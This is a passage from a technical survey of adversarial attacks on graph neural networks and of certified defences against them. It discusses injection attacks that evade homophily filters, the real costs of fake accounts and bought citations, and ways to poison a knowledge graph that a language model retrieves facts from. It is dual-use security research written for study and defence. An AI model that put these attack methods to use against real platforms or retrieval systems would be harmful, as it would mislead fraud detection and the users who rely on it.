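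$$h_u=\cos\Big(x_u,\;\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big).$$

Here N(u) is the set of u's neighbours. With each step the attacker takes to improve $x_w$, w becomes less similar to the target. Injection therefore produces a group of nodes with unusually low homophily, while rewiring hardly changes the overall distribution of homophily. A defender can delete every edge whose ends are less similar than any linked pair in the clean graph. Chen and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the features, injection does no more damage than rewiring against this defence.

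Their remedy for the attacker is to add a reward for blending in:

$$\text{damage}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w\in\text{new}}h_w,$$

where m is the number of new nodes and λ sets the weight of the reward. This is a preference and not a strict limit. Chen and colleagues found that a strict rule would simply remove all the injected edges, because attackers who ignore homophily while optimising the features end up breaking the rule everywhere.

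The table shows the effect of adding the reward to TDGIA, an existing injection attack. Figures are percentage accuracy. The first three columns of results are for the best model that filters dissimilar neighbours. The fourth is for the best of a group of stronger defences, some of which combine filtering with techniques such as adversarial training (training on attacked examples). The last is for a model that ignores links. The Computers dataset is a network of products that people buy together.

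| Graph | Filter, no attack | Filter, TDGIA | Filter, TDGIA with reward | Stronger defence, TDGIA with reward | No links used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 84.1 |
| Arxiv | 70.8 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 63.6 | 52.5 |

The filters stopped nearly all the damage from ordinary injection on Cora and Citeseer, but when the attack included the reward, even the best filtering model did worse than a model that ignored the graph. Against defended models, ordinary injection did less damage than rewiring, while injection with the reward did more.

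However, the reward makes the attack weaker against undefended models. Adding it to TDGIA lowered accuracy, averaged over all the models tested, by less than two points on Cora, Computers and Arxiv, so it mainly shifts damage from undefended models to filtered ones. The stronger defences still withstood most of the attack.

All these attacks happen at test time. A poisoning attacker's nodes would also influence the model's weights and any filter the defender trains, so the results don't show how much the reward would help such an attacker.

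### When the correct answer changes too

An attack counts as successful if it changes the model's prediction without changing the correct answer. A person can check that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat. In a graph, however, an attacker may replace all of a node's neighbours, and Gosch and colleagues ask whether the node's original class is then still correct.

They tested this on synthetic graphs for which they could compute the best possible prediction. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. The generator draws each node's class at random, then draws its features from a bell curve centred on a value for that class. The two centres are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% otherwise, which gives each node about as many same-class and different-class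 links as in Cora.

Gosch and colleagues know these rules, so they can calculate which class is more likely for any node, given the graph and its features. They then linked new test nodes to nodes of the other class. The last four columns give the percentage of test nodes whose more likely class changed.

| K | Best accuracy from features alone (%) | 1 new link | 3 new links | d new links | d + 2 new links |
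|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, Nettack's budget was enough to change the best answer for almost every node. Gosch and colleagues use the term over-robustness for cases where a model keeps its original prediction even though the best answer has changed. At K = 0.5, with a budget of d links to the most similar nodes of the other class, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness. Under Nettack, which finds more damaging links, the share was 11.4%.

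Real graphs have no known generator, so nobody can repeat the calculation on them. But a GCN's predictions on Cora-ML look similarly hard to change. For nodes with a single neighbour, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten new links to nodes of one other class, when the attacker chose nodes with similar features.

The objection is strongest when a change in links reflects a change in the node itself. If a criminal takes over an honest person's account and connects it to a network of bots, the account has become malicious, and a model that still classifies it as honest is wrong.

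In other cases the true class stays the same. A fraudster who links an account to honest users is still a fraudster, and a paper keeps its topic when someone corrupts the record of its citations. Even in the synthetic graphs, the generator draws a node's class before any links, so the attacker's links don't change it. They do change the most reasonable guess for someone who believes the links are genuine. The platform that clears the fraudster is still harmed, but no classifier that treats the links as genuine could be expected to prevent this. A high success rate at d + 2 is therefore evidence that the data can be misleading, and weaker evidence that the GNN has a flaw another model could fix.

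Gosch and colleagues also partly defend existing tests. The same budgets allow many changes that mislead a GNN without altering the best answer. Under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order with or without a correction for changed classes, although weak attacks could produce a different ranking. Conventional tests can therefore still show which of two models is more robust, even if they measure each model's robustness inaccurately.

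Their experiments cover only evasion, but the objection applies equally to direct poisoning attacks because it concerns the target's neighbourhood, not the model's weights. It is weaker against global poisoning. The model that Zügner and Günnemann trained on a poisoned graph was still inaccurate on the clean graph, where every node had its original neighbours, so changed classes cannot explain the errors.

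### Who is supposed to notice

"Unnoticeable" means little unless the threat model specifies who checks the graph and what they can compare it with. A person cannot look over thousands of edges, but can examine one suspicious account or paper and judge whether its links make sense. Chen and colleagues give the example of medical papers that cite many linguistics papers, which a reader would find odd but the degree test would not detect. A reader would not, however, notice a 0.2% change in a fitted exponent.

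The degree test requires the original graph's link counts, and measuring the change in assortativity or in the distribution of homophily also requires data from before the attack. Someone with a full clean copy of the graph could instead compare the two adjacency matrices and list every changed edge, or train on the clean copy. The tests therefore make more sense for someone who kept only summary figures, or whose graph also changes for legitimate reasons between checks.

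A trained filter can work without a clean copy of the graph. GNNGuard learned from the changed graph and resisted most one-edge poisoning attacks in tests by Ngo and colleagues. It compares the two nodes joined by each edge, so it can catch a bad edge that hardly affects the graph's overall statistics. But an attacker who knows about the filter can choose neighbours that have similar features and belong to another class. Gosch and colleagues argue that in a large enough graph, such links can change a node's most likely class with little effect on its homophily.

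Chen and colleagues studied evasion partly because a defender whose data has been poisoned may have no clean data to compare it with. They also showed that a good fit to the training data does not rule out poisoning. After they replaced every label in Cora with a random one, a GCN still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes. A defender could detect this by testing the model on held-out nodes, but only if the attacker has not corrupted the labels of those nodes too.

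## What real systems let an attacker see and change

In most of the experiments above, every change of a given kind is equally easy for the attacker, and nobody refuses it. In real systems, some changes are harder than others, and other people can refuse some of them. For example, a fraudster can easily open ten accounts but can't make ten strangers accept them as friends. The table lists what an outsider, meaning someone without access to the system's own database, can usually see and change.

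| System | What outsiders can read | Creating a node | Whose consent a link needs | Removing a link | Who sets features and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship network | parts, depending on privacy settings | cheap, but the platform deletes many fakes | both users | either user | users write profiles; the platform records behaviour and decides who is fake |
| Follower network | often most of it | as above | the follower's only; a mutual link needs both | either user | as above |
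| Citation graph | nearly everything | requires a paper | the citing side only | rare | authors write texts; authors, editors or indexers choose topics |
| Public blockchain | every transaction | free | the sender only | impossible | the ledger fixes amounts and times; investigators and companies label addresses |
| Bank payments | almost nothing | requires an identity check | usually the payer only | a refund adds a second record | the bank |
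| Openly editable knowledge graph | everything, including past edits | free, but other editors may delete it | nobody | any editor | any editor |

Global attacks such as Metattack usually assume that the attacker can add or remove links between any nodes, but only the openly editable knowledge graph lets outsiders do this. In the other systems, an outsider normally controls at most one end of a link, and in some of them can add links but not remove them.

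### What a fake account costs

Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and an online market sells these confirmations in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of their prices, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a confirmation in the year to July 2025 was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices also varied by country, from $0.08 in Russia and $0.26 in the United States to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

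Confirming the ten accounts that AFGSM's attacker adds for each target would cost $1, at $0.10 per account. Confirming a million accounts, about 5% of the Twitter network that Wang and Gong studied, would cost around $100,000.

However, these prices cover one step of registration, and the account may not last. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, confirmations from one large supplier worked 21% of the time and those from another over 90%. Facebook also removes most fakes quickly. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) report in *Friend or Faux* that it disabled over 2.2 billion accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them during registration or within minutes of it. The fakes that survived and formed connections still made up about 5% of monthly active users.

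Many injection experiments allow the same 5% share of new nodes. But Facebook's fake accounts belong to many owners with different aims, while in NIPA or GANI a single attacker places all the new nodes for one goal. The Facebook figure therefore shows that a graph can contain this many fake nodes, but it doesn't show that one attacker could coordinate them.

### Whether real users accept the link

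Jiang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost, High-impact Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment*, also consider injection easier than rewiring on social networks, partly because many users readily accept requests from strangers. Results from field experiments are more mixed.

The best-known experiment is reported in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), for which Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. The accounts first sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 54.6% accepted. The rate reached about 80% among users who shared at least 11 friends with the fake account. By comparison, in *Devil's Hand*, every target accepts a link from a fake user.

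The jump from 19.3% to 54.6% probably overstates the effect of having a friend in common, since people who accept strangers may have friends who do the same. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *The invisible handshake*, separated the two explanations with an experiment on X. Automated accounts followed thousands of users, only some of whom could see that they shared one connection with the account. Seeing the connection made users 35% more likely to follow back. The same increase would raise the 19.3% acceptance rate on Facebook only to 26%, although many of the Facebook users had more than one friend in common with the fake account.

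Similarity matters more. *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reported that users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own political party. The difference was nine percentage points, which implies follow-back rates of roughly 14% and 5%. If a model's classes were political parties, users would therefore most often refuse links between classes, which is the kind Metattack mostly adds.

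Platforms also limit how fast an account can form links. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues planned to follow 6,000 people over two weeks, but Twitter blocked their eight accounts from following anyone else after two days, when they had followed 842 people, or about 105 per account. At a follow-back rate of 14%, an account would have to follow about 180 people to gain 25 mutual links, the average in Wang and Gong's Twitter graph. Determined spammers have nevertheless gained that many. The same graph contains 18 million links between fraudulent and normal accounts, or about 124 for each known fraudulent account.

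Boshmaf and colleagues found that Facebook users with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger's request. Users with more friends are also harder to misclassify, which limits targeted attacks more than global ones.

### What attempts and acceptances reveal

On a social network, gaining a link can also reveal data, but threat models usually treat what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change as separate assumptions. In the 2011 experiment, the share of users who showed a fake account their birth date rose from 3.5% before they accepted its request to 72.4% afterwards, and the share who showed it an email address rose from 2.4% to 71.8%. Among friends of friends, about 1.09 million people, the share with a visible birth date rose from 4.5% to 53.8%. These percentages are historical because Facebook has since changed its privacy settings, but an attacker with a few accepted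 links can still see more than one with none.

The platform learns from the attempts too. Breuer and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, designed a detector called SybilEdge that examines whom a new account tries to befriend. If the account's choices are independent of one another, the odds that it is fake are

$$\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{real})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{r_j^{S}}{r_j^{B}}.$$

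Here π is the share of new accounts that are fake, and the product runs over the users j who received a request. The probability of choosing user j is $r_j^{S}$ for a fake account and $r_j^{B}$ for a real one.

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and an account sends ten friend requests, each to a user whom fake accounts are 1.5 times as likely as real ones to choose. The probability that the account is fake rises from 5% to 75% before anyone answers. Breuer and colleagues found that 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to be chosen by one type of account as by the other. SybilEdge also uses the answers, since some users are much more likely to accept real accounts than fake ones. An attack budget that counts only completed links leaves out the evidence that these requests and answers provide.

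Facebook also had far more labels than the usual benchmarks. It had confident labels, fake or real, for most of its active users, so one false label would do much less harm there than among Cora's 140 training labels. Facebook usually had no label for an account until it had been active for several weeks, so a new fake account resembles AFGSM's unlabelled nodes more than NIPA's labelled ones.

### Giving each link its own price

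Wang and Gong built some of these differences into an attack. Let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker changes the link between u and v, and 0 otherwise, and let $C_{uv}$ be the price of that change. The attacker solves

$$\min_B\sum_{u<v}B_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{FNR}=1,\quad \sum_vB_{uv}\le K\ \text{for every }u.$$

FNR is again the false negative rate for the attacker's chosen accounts, and the cap K reflects limits such as a maximum number of friends. Wang and Gong tested three price lists:

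- **Equal.** Every change costs 1.
- **Uniform.** Each pair of nodes gets a random price between 1 and 10.
- **Categorical.** A change between two fraudulent accounts costs 1. A change between a fraudulent account and a hijacked normal account costs 10. A change between a fraudulent account and any other normal account costs 100, because the attacker would have to bribe or hack its owner.

In the categorical case, the attacker has hijacked 100 randomly chosen normal accounts. The attacker never changes links between two normal users. Wang and Gong stress that the values 1, 10 and 100 are not estimates of real prices and only make some links harder to obtain than others.

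The exact problem is too hard to solve, so the attacker considers only pairs that include a target and lets each $B_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker also replaces the condition FNR = 1 with a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the targets' reputation scores, where a negative score means honest. The attacker then alternates between updating the scores and adjusting the links, and finally rounds the links to 0 or 1 without exceeding the cap.

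The penalty shows how prices steer the attack. In the next round of updating, a new link from target u to user v changes u's score by $w\,p_v$, where w is the weight of a link and $p_v$ is v's score. The link is worth its price only if

$$\lambda\,w\,|p_v|>C_{uv}\quad\text{and}\quad p_v<0.$$

With the default settings for categorical prices, λ = 10,000 and w = 0.01, a link that costs 1 is worth adding only if the neighbour's score is below −0.01, and a link that costs 100 only if the score is below −1. The attacker will therefore link to a stranger only if the stranger has a very good reputation, and to another fraudulent account only if that account already looks honest.

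The table shows the false negative rate for 100 targets with K = 20. Before the attack, the rate was 0 for LinLBP, the detector that spreads reputation scores, and 0.05 for the GCN.

| Graph and victim | Targets | Equal | Uniform | Categorical | Does the victim retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, LinLBP | random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | no training stage; scores recomputed |
| Twitter, LinLBP | connected group | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | same |
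| Twitter, LinLBP | close to normal users | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | same |
| Facebook, LinLBP | random | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | same |
| Facebook, LinLBP | connected group | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 | same |
| Facebook, LinLBP | close to normal users | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 | same |
| Facebook, GCN | connected group | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 | implied, not stated |

Wang and Gong call theirs an evasion attack because it doesn't change the labels that LinLBP starts from. So none of the Twitter results in the table measure the effect of retraining a GNN.

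On Twitter, categorical prices hardly weakened the attack, but they changed which links the attacker chose. For the connected group of targets, the attacker changed nearly 2,000 links under each price list, and only 40 of these changes were the same under equal and categorical prices. Categorical prices protected the Facebook graph more. An average user there has 44 links, compared with 25 on Twitter, so 20 changes are a smaller share of a target's neighbourhood.

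The total costs also indicate which kinds of links the attacker changed. The categorical attacks on Twitter cost about 14 or 15 per change, so at most 14% of the changes can have involved normal users whose accounts the attacker had not hijacked. On Facebook with random targets, the average was 10.2, almost exactly the cost of a link to a hijacked account, so most of that attack probably used the 100 hijacked accounts. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that an attacker who already controls 100 normal accounts rarely needs strangers' consent. Wang and Gong did not test an attacker with no hijacked accounts.

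With equal prices, the attack also raised the share of normal users whom LinLBP wrongly flagged on the Facebook graph from 1% to about 10%, which a platform might notice.

### Citation graphs

The citing author alone decides what to cite, but a paper's reference list normally stays fixed after publication. New links therefore come from new papers, so node injection describes an outsider's options better than rewiring does.

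How hard it is for an attacker to add a paper to a citation index depends on who runs the index. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, used a language model to write 20 articles by a fictional author, created a Google Scholar profile for that author and bought 50 citations. Scopus is harder to enter because an independent board reviews the journals it covers. For five real authors with suspicious profiles, 96% of the citations that Google Scholar counted in their peak year were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for similar authors.

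Getting a fabricated paper into a journal is much more expensive. According to *Fake publications in biomedical science*, paper mills, which write and place papers for paying customers, charge between $1,000 and $25,000 per paper. At those prices, adding 5% more nodes to Cora, or 135 papers, would cost between $135,000 and $3.4 million.

Even so, fabricated papers are common. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* puts the number of suspected paper-mill articles over 20 years at more than 400,000 and adds that mills often cite their own output. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022, which traced over 90% of them to three mills and found that more than 40% of the citations went to one another's work. Attacks that allow links among new nodes, such as NIPA and AFGSM, are closer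 to this behaviour than GANI, which forbids such links.

Bought citations can leave an obvious pattern. The ten papers that most often cited one of the suspicious authors all cited the same 45 articles, creating 450 links. In 18 of the 50 citing papers that Ibrahim and colleagues examined, the suspicious author appeared in the bibliography but not in the main text. The buyers apparently had no need to spread the links more carefully, but an attacker who wanted to mislead a model could do so.

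Publishers can change citation data in a way that ordinary authors cannot, because they send each paper's reference list to Crossref, a registry whose data feeds citation databases such as Dimensions and OpenAlex. *Sneaked references* (2023) found references in these records that were not in the published papers, and genuine references that were missing from the records. A graph built from the registry can therefore gain and lose links even when no author has changed a reference list.

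*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger case. The records of 2,782 papers in one journal contained at least 80,205 false references, about 29 per paper, all citing the same journal. One article gained 6,059 of them. Dimensions credited it with about 1,700 citations and OpenAlex with about 1,800, so most of the false references to it did not reach either database. The researchers saw no reason to blame the article's authors.

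Those 80,205 references outnumber all the links in the PubMed benchmark, but they are a tiny part of the real citation graph. The researchers also screened 47 million documents for the same problem. Even if each document had only one genuine reference, the false ones would make up less than 0.2% of the total, far below the 5% of links changed in a global attack of that size. But the article with 6,059 false citations had far more changes than the d + 2 that Nettack would allow for an ordinary paper.

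The case was discovered because someone noticed that a three-month-old article already had 237 citations. Besançon and colleagues checked the records by comparing each registered reference with the text of the paper. A second method, which compared the ends of the two reference lists, gave a total within 1% of the first. A defender can check a citation graph this way because most of its links can be compared with a document, which is not true of friendship links.

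### Payment records

On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, anyone can read every transaction, create addresses for free and pay any address without its owner's consent. Each payment costs the amount sent plus a fee. Nobody can delete a payment afterwards, so an attacker can add links but not remove them.

What the attacker can add depends on how the analyst turns the ledger into a graph. If the nodes are addresses and the links are payments, an attacker can link their own address to a stranger's by sending a small sum. If the nodes are transactions and the links follow the money from one transaction to the next, the attacker cannot link two existing nodes, because the sources of a recorded transaction never change. An outsider can attach a new transaction to an existing one only if they control the existing one's proceeds.

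The effect of a small unsolicited payment also depends on the analyst's other choices. The payment has little influence in a model that weights links by value, but it counts as much as any other payment in a model that records only whether two addresses have dealt with each other. It also changes the recipient's features if these include the number of payments received. As with fake followers, a stranger's payment has no direct effect on the recipient if the model uses only the payments an address sends.

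Outsiders have far less access to bank records. A customer sees little beyond their own payments, so even Structack's attacker, who sees only the links, knows more than most bank customers could. Opening an account requires an identity check, which makes it hard to add many new nodes. Full-graph attacks on bank data therefore mainly model insiders or thieves who have copied the database.

### Knowledge graphs

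A knowledge graph stores facts as links of different types between entities, such as a "capital of" link from one place to another. In Wikidata, for example, anyone can read the whole graph, create an entity, and add or remove most links. These edits do not need the agreement of the people and organisations that the entities represent.

An entity's class is also a statement there, such as "this item is an instance of a company". An attacker can therefore change links, features and labels with the same kind of edit, but most threat models treat these as separate permissions with separate budgets.

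The attacker's main obstacle is other editors, who can see and reverse each change and restrict who edits a page. How long an edit survives matters because the owner of a model may copy the graph while a false statement is in place. The statement then stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the original. The usual budget counts only the number of changes, so an edit that lasts a minute counts the same as one that lasts a year.

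*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) includes knowledge graphs among the main applications of GNNs, along with systems in which a language model retrieves facts from a graph before answering. A false fact in the graph can mislead such a system without any retraining. The attacker tampers with stored data, as in poisoning, but the model's weights stay fixed, as in evasion. If software builds the graph by extracting facts from documents, an attacker without permission to edit the graph may still be able to add a false fact by publishing a document that the software will read. This presents the same difficulty as attacks on text features, because the software may not extract the links the attacker intended.

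### Ordinary fraud and attacks on graph models

The fake accounts, bought citations and false references above are documented cases of tampering with real graphs, but not documented attacks on graph models. Buyers of citations apparently wanted higher citation counts, and fake accounts mostly serve scams, spam and political campaigns.

Such tampering can still poison a model by accident, because anyone who trains on the data also trains on the false links. The damage is probably smaller than in the experiments, because nobody chose the links for their effect on training. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, random links did less harm than chosen ones. But fraudsters' links are not random, and fraudsters who try to look like honest users may create the same misleading links an attack algorithm would choose.

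It is also unclear how often the target would be a GCN. Wang and Gong note that companies have detected malware and fake accounts with methods that spread reputation scores along links. Bahi judges that the GNN designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed. The type of model matters because attacks transfer poorly between these types. On the Facebook graph, Nettack had a false negative rate of 0.64 against a GCN but only 0.22 against LinLBP. An owner who tested LinLBP only with Nettack would have greatly underestimated the danger.

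Large platforms also combine the graph with other defences. A fake Facebook account has to pass registration checks before it can affect a graph model, and then avoid being reported by users. In the 2011 experiment, Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 fake accounts, all after users had flagged them. Poisoning experiments that start with the fake nodes already in place measure the damage once these defences have failed.

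### What the stronger assumptions cover

The permissions in the first table are those of outsiders who have not broken into anything. An employee with access to the database can change any link, and so can a hacker who steals that employee's password. The false references in Crossref show that someone who supplies part of the data can have much the same power over that part as an insider, even if they don't work for the model's owner.

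What attackers are permitted to do, and the price of fake accounts, can also change over time. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards used to verify fake accounts by phone. If the law works, fake accounts will become more expensive there. A new supplier or a looser registration rule could make them cheaper again, and a defence that relied on the higher price might then fail.

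A broad threat model protects against such surprises, much as assuming full knowledge protects against leaks. Let $\Phi_{\text{out}}$ be the set of graphs that an outsider can produce and $\Phi_{\text{all}}$ the set that free rewiring allows. If every graph in the first set also belongs to the second, then

$$\min_{G'\in\Phi_{\text{all}}}\text{accuracy}(G')\;\le\;\min_{G'\in\Phi_{\text{out}}}\text{accuracy}(G').$$

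A model that remains accurate on every graph in the larger set is therefore safe from the outsider too.

This holds only if the outsider's options are a subset. Free rewiring keeps the set of nodes fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who opens new accounts, however cheap they are. A budget of d + 2 also doesn't cover a journal's records that add 6,059 citations to one article. Threat models that look unrealistically generous to the attacker can therefore still leave out things people have already done.

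## What defences can guarantee against each kind of attacker

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, and a better attack can overturn the result, as adaptive attacks have done. A certificate instead proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. With Φ(G) again standing for the set of graphs that the threat model permits, a certificate for node v proves that

$$f_{\theta^*(G')}(G')_v=f_{\theta^*(G)}(G)_v\quad\text{for every }G'\in\Phi(G),$$

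where θ\*(G) is the set of weights that training on G produces. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, including how the defence works. It gives no protection against changes that Φ(G) leaves out.

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper limit.

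A neural network that ignores links has a perfect certificate against edge changes, because no edge can affect it. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on Cora-ML. It classified 74.0% of test nodes correctly, compared with 78.8% for a GCN. An attacker could rewire the whole graph without lowering the model's accuracy, but might lower it with a few false labels. A certificate against edge changes is therefore useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of a model that ignores links.

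### Partition and vote

Most certificates against poisoning use a method called partition and vote:

1. Split the data that the attacker might change into k parts, using a rule that the attacker cannot influence.
2. Train a separate model on each part. Fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Let every model vote on each node, and choose the class with the most votes.

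If each change reaches only one part, r changes can alter at most r models. An altered model does the most harm when it switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With $n_A$ votes for the leader and $n_B$ for the runner-up, the prediction is therefore safe as long as

$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader.

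Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18, and each changed edge can alter at most one vote. Seven changes can then produce at worst a 25–25 tie, so the result is guaranteed against seven changes if ties favour the leader, but only six if they favour the runner-up. Neither guarantee covers the eight changes that Nettack is allowed to make to an average node in Cora-ML. A unanimous vote of 50 models would be safe against at most 25 changes.

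Splitting the training data among more models allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model with less data. Image collections are large enough for this. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 models still gets 50, and this method has achieved a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels.

### Why sparse graphs need synthetic labels and links

Graphs have far fewer labels to divide among the models. Gosch, Chen and colleagues split Cora-ML's 843 training labels into 80 parts of about ten each. They used half of each part to decide when to stop training each model, which left about five labels for seven classes. The voting GCNs were only about 40% accurate.

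Splitting a graph's edges into many parts also leaves few edges in each. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so splitting it into 800 parts leaves about ten edges per part. With more than about 30 parts, the vote was already less accurate than a model that ignores edges.

Their method, ST-GPA, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, fills each part with synthetic data. For labels, it starts by spreading the part's few known labels along the links:

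$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\,\tilde A\,S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

Y holds the known labels, S holds each node's score for each class, and $\tilde A$ is the rescaled adjacency matrix. Each step passes scores to neighbours and adds back some of the original labels, with α set to 0.9. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class then receive that class as a pseudo-label. A GNN trains on the enlarged set and adds its own 50 most confident predictions per class to it.

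To add synthetic edges, the method trains a GNN on each sparse part and links the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class. Each part can receive as many synthetic edges as the whole original graph had edges, or up to 20 times as many. In Cora-ML, these far outnumber the ten or so real edges in each part. The models learn mainly from features and labels, which the attacker cannot change in this setting, so much of their resistance comes from using very little of the real topology.

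The pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges in each part depend only on that part and on data assumed to be clean. One false label or edge therefore still affects only one model, so the synthetic data does not weaken the guarantee.

Without an attack, accuracy recovered to around 80% when the researchers split the labels, 76% when they split the edges and 67% when they split both. Splitting only the labels matched the accuracy of an ordinary GCN. With 80 parts, the guarantee can cover up to 40 false labels, or nearly 5% of the training labels in Cora-ML, but it reaches this limit only when the vote is unanimous.

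With 800 parts, the guarantee against edge changes can cover up to 400 edges, about 5% of those in Cora-ML. The gain is smaller than this coverage suggests, because edge changes can't affect models that ignore links, and those models were 68% to 74% accurate on the four main test graphs. An accuracy of 76% is only a few points higher.

Guarantees against both kinds of change are weaker still. On the small graphs, Gosch, Chen and colleagues could use only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were provably safe from even one change. On PubMed, which has more labels and edges, they could use 250 parts.

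Actual robustness may be higher than these proofs show. Edge changes designed for a single GCN barely affected the vote of 800 models, but nobody has yet designed a poisoning attack for this kind of defence. ST-GPA depends on homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, so it is a poor choice for graphs like Squirrel and Chameleon.

### If the attacker can edit features

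ST-GPA uses node features to decide which part each label or edge goes into. It hashes the features into a number that looks random, divides that number by k, the number of parts, and uses the remainder to select the part. This makes the split independent of the labels and edges, but only if the features are clean.

Suppose the defender splits both labels and edges, and an attacker changes one word in a labelled paper with six links. The hash changes completely, so the label and all six links can move to different parts. Each move can alter two models, the one that loses the item and the one that gains it, so the edit can alter up to 14 models, twice as many as the 32–18 vote can withstand.

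The defender could prevent these moves by hashing fixed node numbers instead. But every model also trains on the complete feature matrix, so even one edited word can affect all of them, which reduces the guarantee to zero. A new node could also affect every model, since the method could give it synthetic links in every part. ST-GPA therefore offers no guarantee against the attackers in NIPA, AFGSM or GANI.

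### One injected node under an edge budget and a node budget

PGNNCert, which Li and colleagues published in March 2025, is meant to cover arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and features. It hashes node numbers and offers two ways to split the graph.

The edge-centric version puts each edge into one part. Every part contains all the nodes, but a new node can influence other nodes only in parts where it has an edge. It can therefore alter at most as many models as it has edges.

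The node-centric version replaces each link with two one-way links, one in each direction. All the links leading out of a node go into the same part. A GNN updates each node using only its incoming links, so a new node can influence others in just one part, however many links it has. The drawback is that a link between existing nodes now lies in two parts, one for each direction.

| Change | Models altered at most, edge-centric | Models altered at most, node-centric |
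|---|---|---|
| Add or delete one edge | 1 | 2 |
| Add a node with 5 links | 5 | 1 |
| Add a node with 100 links | 100, or all of them if there are fewer | 1 |
| Edit the features of a node with d links | d | 1 |

If the vote is 32–18 and ties go to the leader, the defender can tolerate seven altered models. Under the edge-centric split, the guarantee covers seven changed edges, or one new node with at most seven links. Under the node-centric split, it covers seven new nodes with any number of links, but only three changed edges.

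In Li and colleagues' experiments, using 50 models lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 83% or 85% on PubMed, depending on the split. With 60 models and the node-centric split, certified accuracy on Cora-ML was 58.8% when the attacker could alter 25 models.

However, Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran the node-centric version of PGNNCert on the same data and found that its certified accuracy against edge changes was always lower than that of a model that ignores links. The comparison is just as unfavourable for injected nodes, because the ones PGNNCert allows have no training labels and so cannot affect a model that ignores links.

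They also dispute the guarantee for edited features in node classification, because every node appears in every part. The objection is correct for labelled nodes, since all the models train on their features, and for the target, since all the models use its features to classify it. One edit to either can change every vote. The proof still holds for other unlabelled nodes, which affect a model only through their links. So PGNNCert's guarantee is narrower than "arbitrary" suggests, and it does not cover false labels.

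### Random deletion against injected nodes

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can add up to ρ nodes, each with at most τ edges and any features. The defender makes 1,000 random copies of the graph rather than splitting it. In each copy, every edge disappears with probability $p_e$, and every node loses all its edges with probability $p_n$. The defender trains a model on each copy and takes a vote among the models' predictions.

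A copy is safe if the random deletions happen to remove all the attacker's links. For each new node, this happens if the node itself loses all its edges, or if every one of its links disappears separately. The probability that it happens for all ρ nodes is at least

$$\tilde p=\big(p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}.$$

If $p_A$ is a lower limit on the leading class's share of the votes and $p_B$ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, the prediction is safe when

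$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1.$$

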